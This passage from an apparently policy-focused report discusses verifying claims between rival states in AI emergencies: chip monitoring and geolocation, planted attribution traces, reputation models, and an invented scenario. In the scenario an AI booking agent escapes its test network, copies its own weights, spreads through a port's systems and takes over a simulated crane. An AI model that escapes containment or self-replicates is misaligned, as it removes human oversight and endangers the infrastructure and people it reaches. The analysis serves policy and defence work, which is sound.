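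They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, take snapshots of its memory and compare them with the work the owner had declared. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips, but that most of the tools they surveyed needed years of research. In principle such a device reveals only a yes or a no, but a state would have to trust that its rival had not designed it to reveal more.

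A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But a thief who extracts the chip's secret key can answer from somewhere else.

These tools are better at detecting a large project than at finding one stray copy. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips can account for 99.5 per cent of its work. The remaining 50 chips are far too few to train a leading model, but they could run six copies of a model that needs eight chips. Hardware that would satisfy inspectors enforcing a limit on training could therefore fail to prove that no copy is still running.

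Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can visit data centres and count chips today, and interviews and whistleblower protections can help verify almost any claim. This helps if governments are willing, but the history Coe and Vaynman describe suggests that rivals will often refuse access.

### Objections to the classification

Verifiability is a matter of degree and of time, so each yes in the table should have a deadline attached. A claim that takes five days to confirm can't be verified in time for a decision due tomorrow. But the recipient can shorten the delay. Services Australia took five days to confirm OpenAI's warning, though it had the skills to check it much sooner. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock. Information Age reports that the centre went on testing overnight once the work had started,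 and that the agency's penetration testers, who try to break into its systems to find weaknesses, helped to confirm the flaw.

Somebody may also have planted the evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a hidden record of how it was built, and the record pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky recognized the record as a forgery within about a month because it did not match the rest of the program. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

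Attackers can plant false traces, which limits how much any trace can prove. If one in twenty other attackers would leave a certain group's traces on purpose, finding those traces can multiply the odds that the group is responsible by at most 20, however exact the match. Planting weakens claims about origin most. It weakens claims about severity less, at least when the concern is exaggeration, because a model that breaks into the recipient's own test network really can break into it. The recipient should worry more that a sample understates the danger.

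Some scholars would object that states often believe each other without proof. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other indefinitely. In her theory, a reputation for honesty makes honest communication possible, and a state caught bluffing is less able to communicate and less likely to get what it wants in the near future. A record of honesty could then make a rival more likely to believe even the parts of a warning it can't check.

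The size of the effect depends on how often lies come to light. In this report's own simple model, *V* is what a state gains from being believed in a later emergency, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes a lie, and *δ* is the weight the state puts on the next emergency relative to the present one. If exposure permanently destroys its credibility, the state's expected loss from a lie is *qVδ*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* at 0.9 and certain exposure, that is nine times *V*, which should deter most lies. The expected loss falls to 0.9 times *V* if the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, and to zero if nobody can ever find out.

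Reputation therefore helps most with claims that later events will prove true or false. The next copy to appear will expose a false statement that an outbreak is over, but a false denial that anyone read a stolen file may never be discovered. The joint reviews that Godek and Elmgren recommend would help by raising *q*. Reputation also helps less when emergencies are rare. If serious ones come ten years apart and a government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, *δ* is only about 0.35, and even a state certain to be exposed loses only about half of *V*. Routine notices about minor incidents would give the two states more chances to build a record.

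But a good record can mislead. *Honestly Dishonest* describes an older model by Joel Sobel in which the sender may be a friend or an enemy, and even an enemy may tell the truth to look like a friend. A rival might send ten accurate notices about small incidents and then lie about a large one. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* warns that better records of past honesty make senders more credible but not necessarily more honest. The threat never to believe a liar again is also hard to carry out when both states are in danger, because a state that ignores a true warning harms itself.

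The last objection is that a shared hazard changes behaviour only if each government believes it is shared. This correctly describes what officials will do. The recipient may ignore an honest report of severity if it thinks the sender cares as much about gaining an advantage as about the common danger, even when the sender cares almost entirely about the danger.

The facts still matter, because they determine who gets hurt and governments can use them to correct mistaken beliefs. A state that doubts it is in danger from an open-weight model can download the model and use it to attack its own networks. It is much harder to show what a rival fears. The table's second-to-last column describes the danger, so a government using it in an emergency would also have to judge what the other side believes.

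### An invented emergency, from the first hour to the first month

This example is invented, including its working channel between Beijing and Washington. A company in Shanghai is testing an AI agent that books space on container ships. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, Los Angeles time, the agent escapes from its test network. An hour later, Beijing notifies Washington through the new channel that the agent has entered the booking system at the port of Los Angeles. Beijing names a server and a file, calls the incident minor, says the company has stopped the agent, and attaches a hash of the company's test log.

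| | First hour | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest kind of emergency | Agent in foreign systems | Self-replicating system | Theft of weights |
| Occurrence | Unconfirmed, but easy to check | Confirmed | Escape confirmed, and theft confirmed by a purchase |
| Origin | Beijing's word | Model identified, intention unknown | Log supports an accident, thief unknown |
| Severity | Beijing's word | Tested on a captured copy | Tested, though others may have altered their copies |
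| Containment | Beijing's word | Claim disproved | Unverifiable for both states |
| Hazard shared | Apparently little | Strongly | Strongly as regards the thieves, little as regards the captured copy |

In the first hour, American officials have little more than Beijing's word to go on, because nobody at the port has looked at the server. The admission embarrasses Beijing, so the break-in is probably real. The word "minor" is weak evidence, because Beijing wants a calm reaction. American officials would be wise to search the server at once and wait for the result before closing the port.

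By noon the port's engineers have found the file and a complete copy of the model, which is trying to reach other machines. The company had not stopped every copy, which moves the emergency to a different row of the table. The engineers run the copy on an isolated network, where it takes over a simulated crane in two hours, so they no longer need Beijing's opinion on how severe the threat is.

That evening the Chinese port of Ningbo finds a copy too, and the two governments agree to clean their networks at the same hour on Monday. Neither can watch the other do it, but each can believe the other's promise to start on time because both need the cleanup to succeed.

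Two weeks later the company opens its log. The hash matches the one attached to the notice, and the agent's requests match the port's records line by line, which supports the account of an accident. But an entry from 2.20 a.m. records the agent copying its weights. Somebody could have known about the copying 40 minutes before Beijing called the incident minor. Washington can't tell from the log whether the officials who wrote the notice had read that entry, and it will probably give less weight to the word "minor" next time.

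In the fourth week, criminals offer an altered version of the model for sale. An undercover officer buys it, and engineers confirm that it was made from the same weights. Both governments want to catch the sellers, but neither can find out how many copies exist.

American laboratories still have the copy of the weights from the port. Beijing asks Washington to destroy it, and Washington replies that it has done so. The United States is now the sender, and it would give the same assurance if it had kept the weights. Beijing has no way to check.
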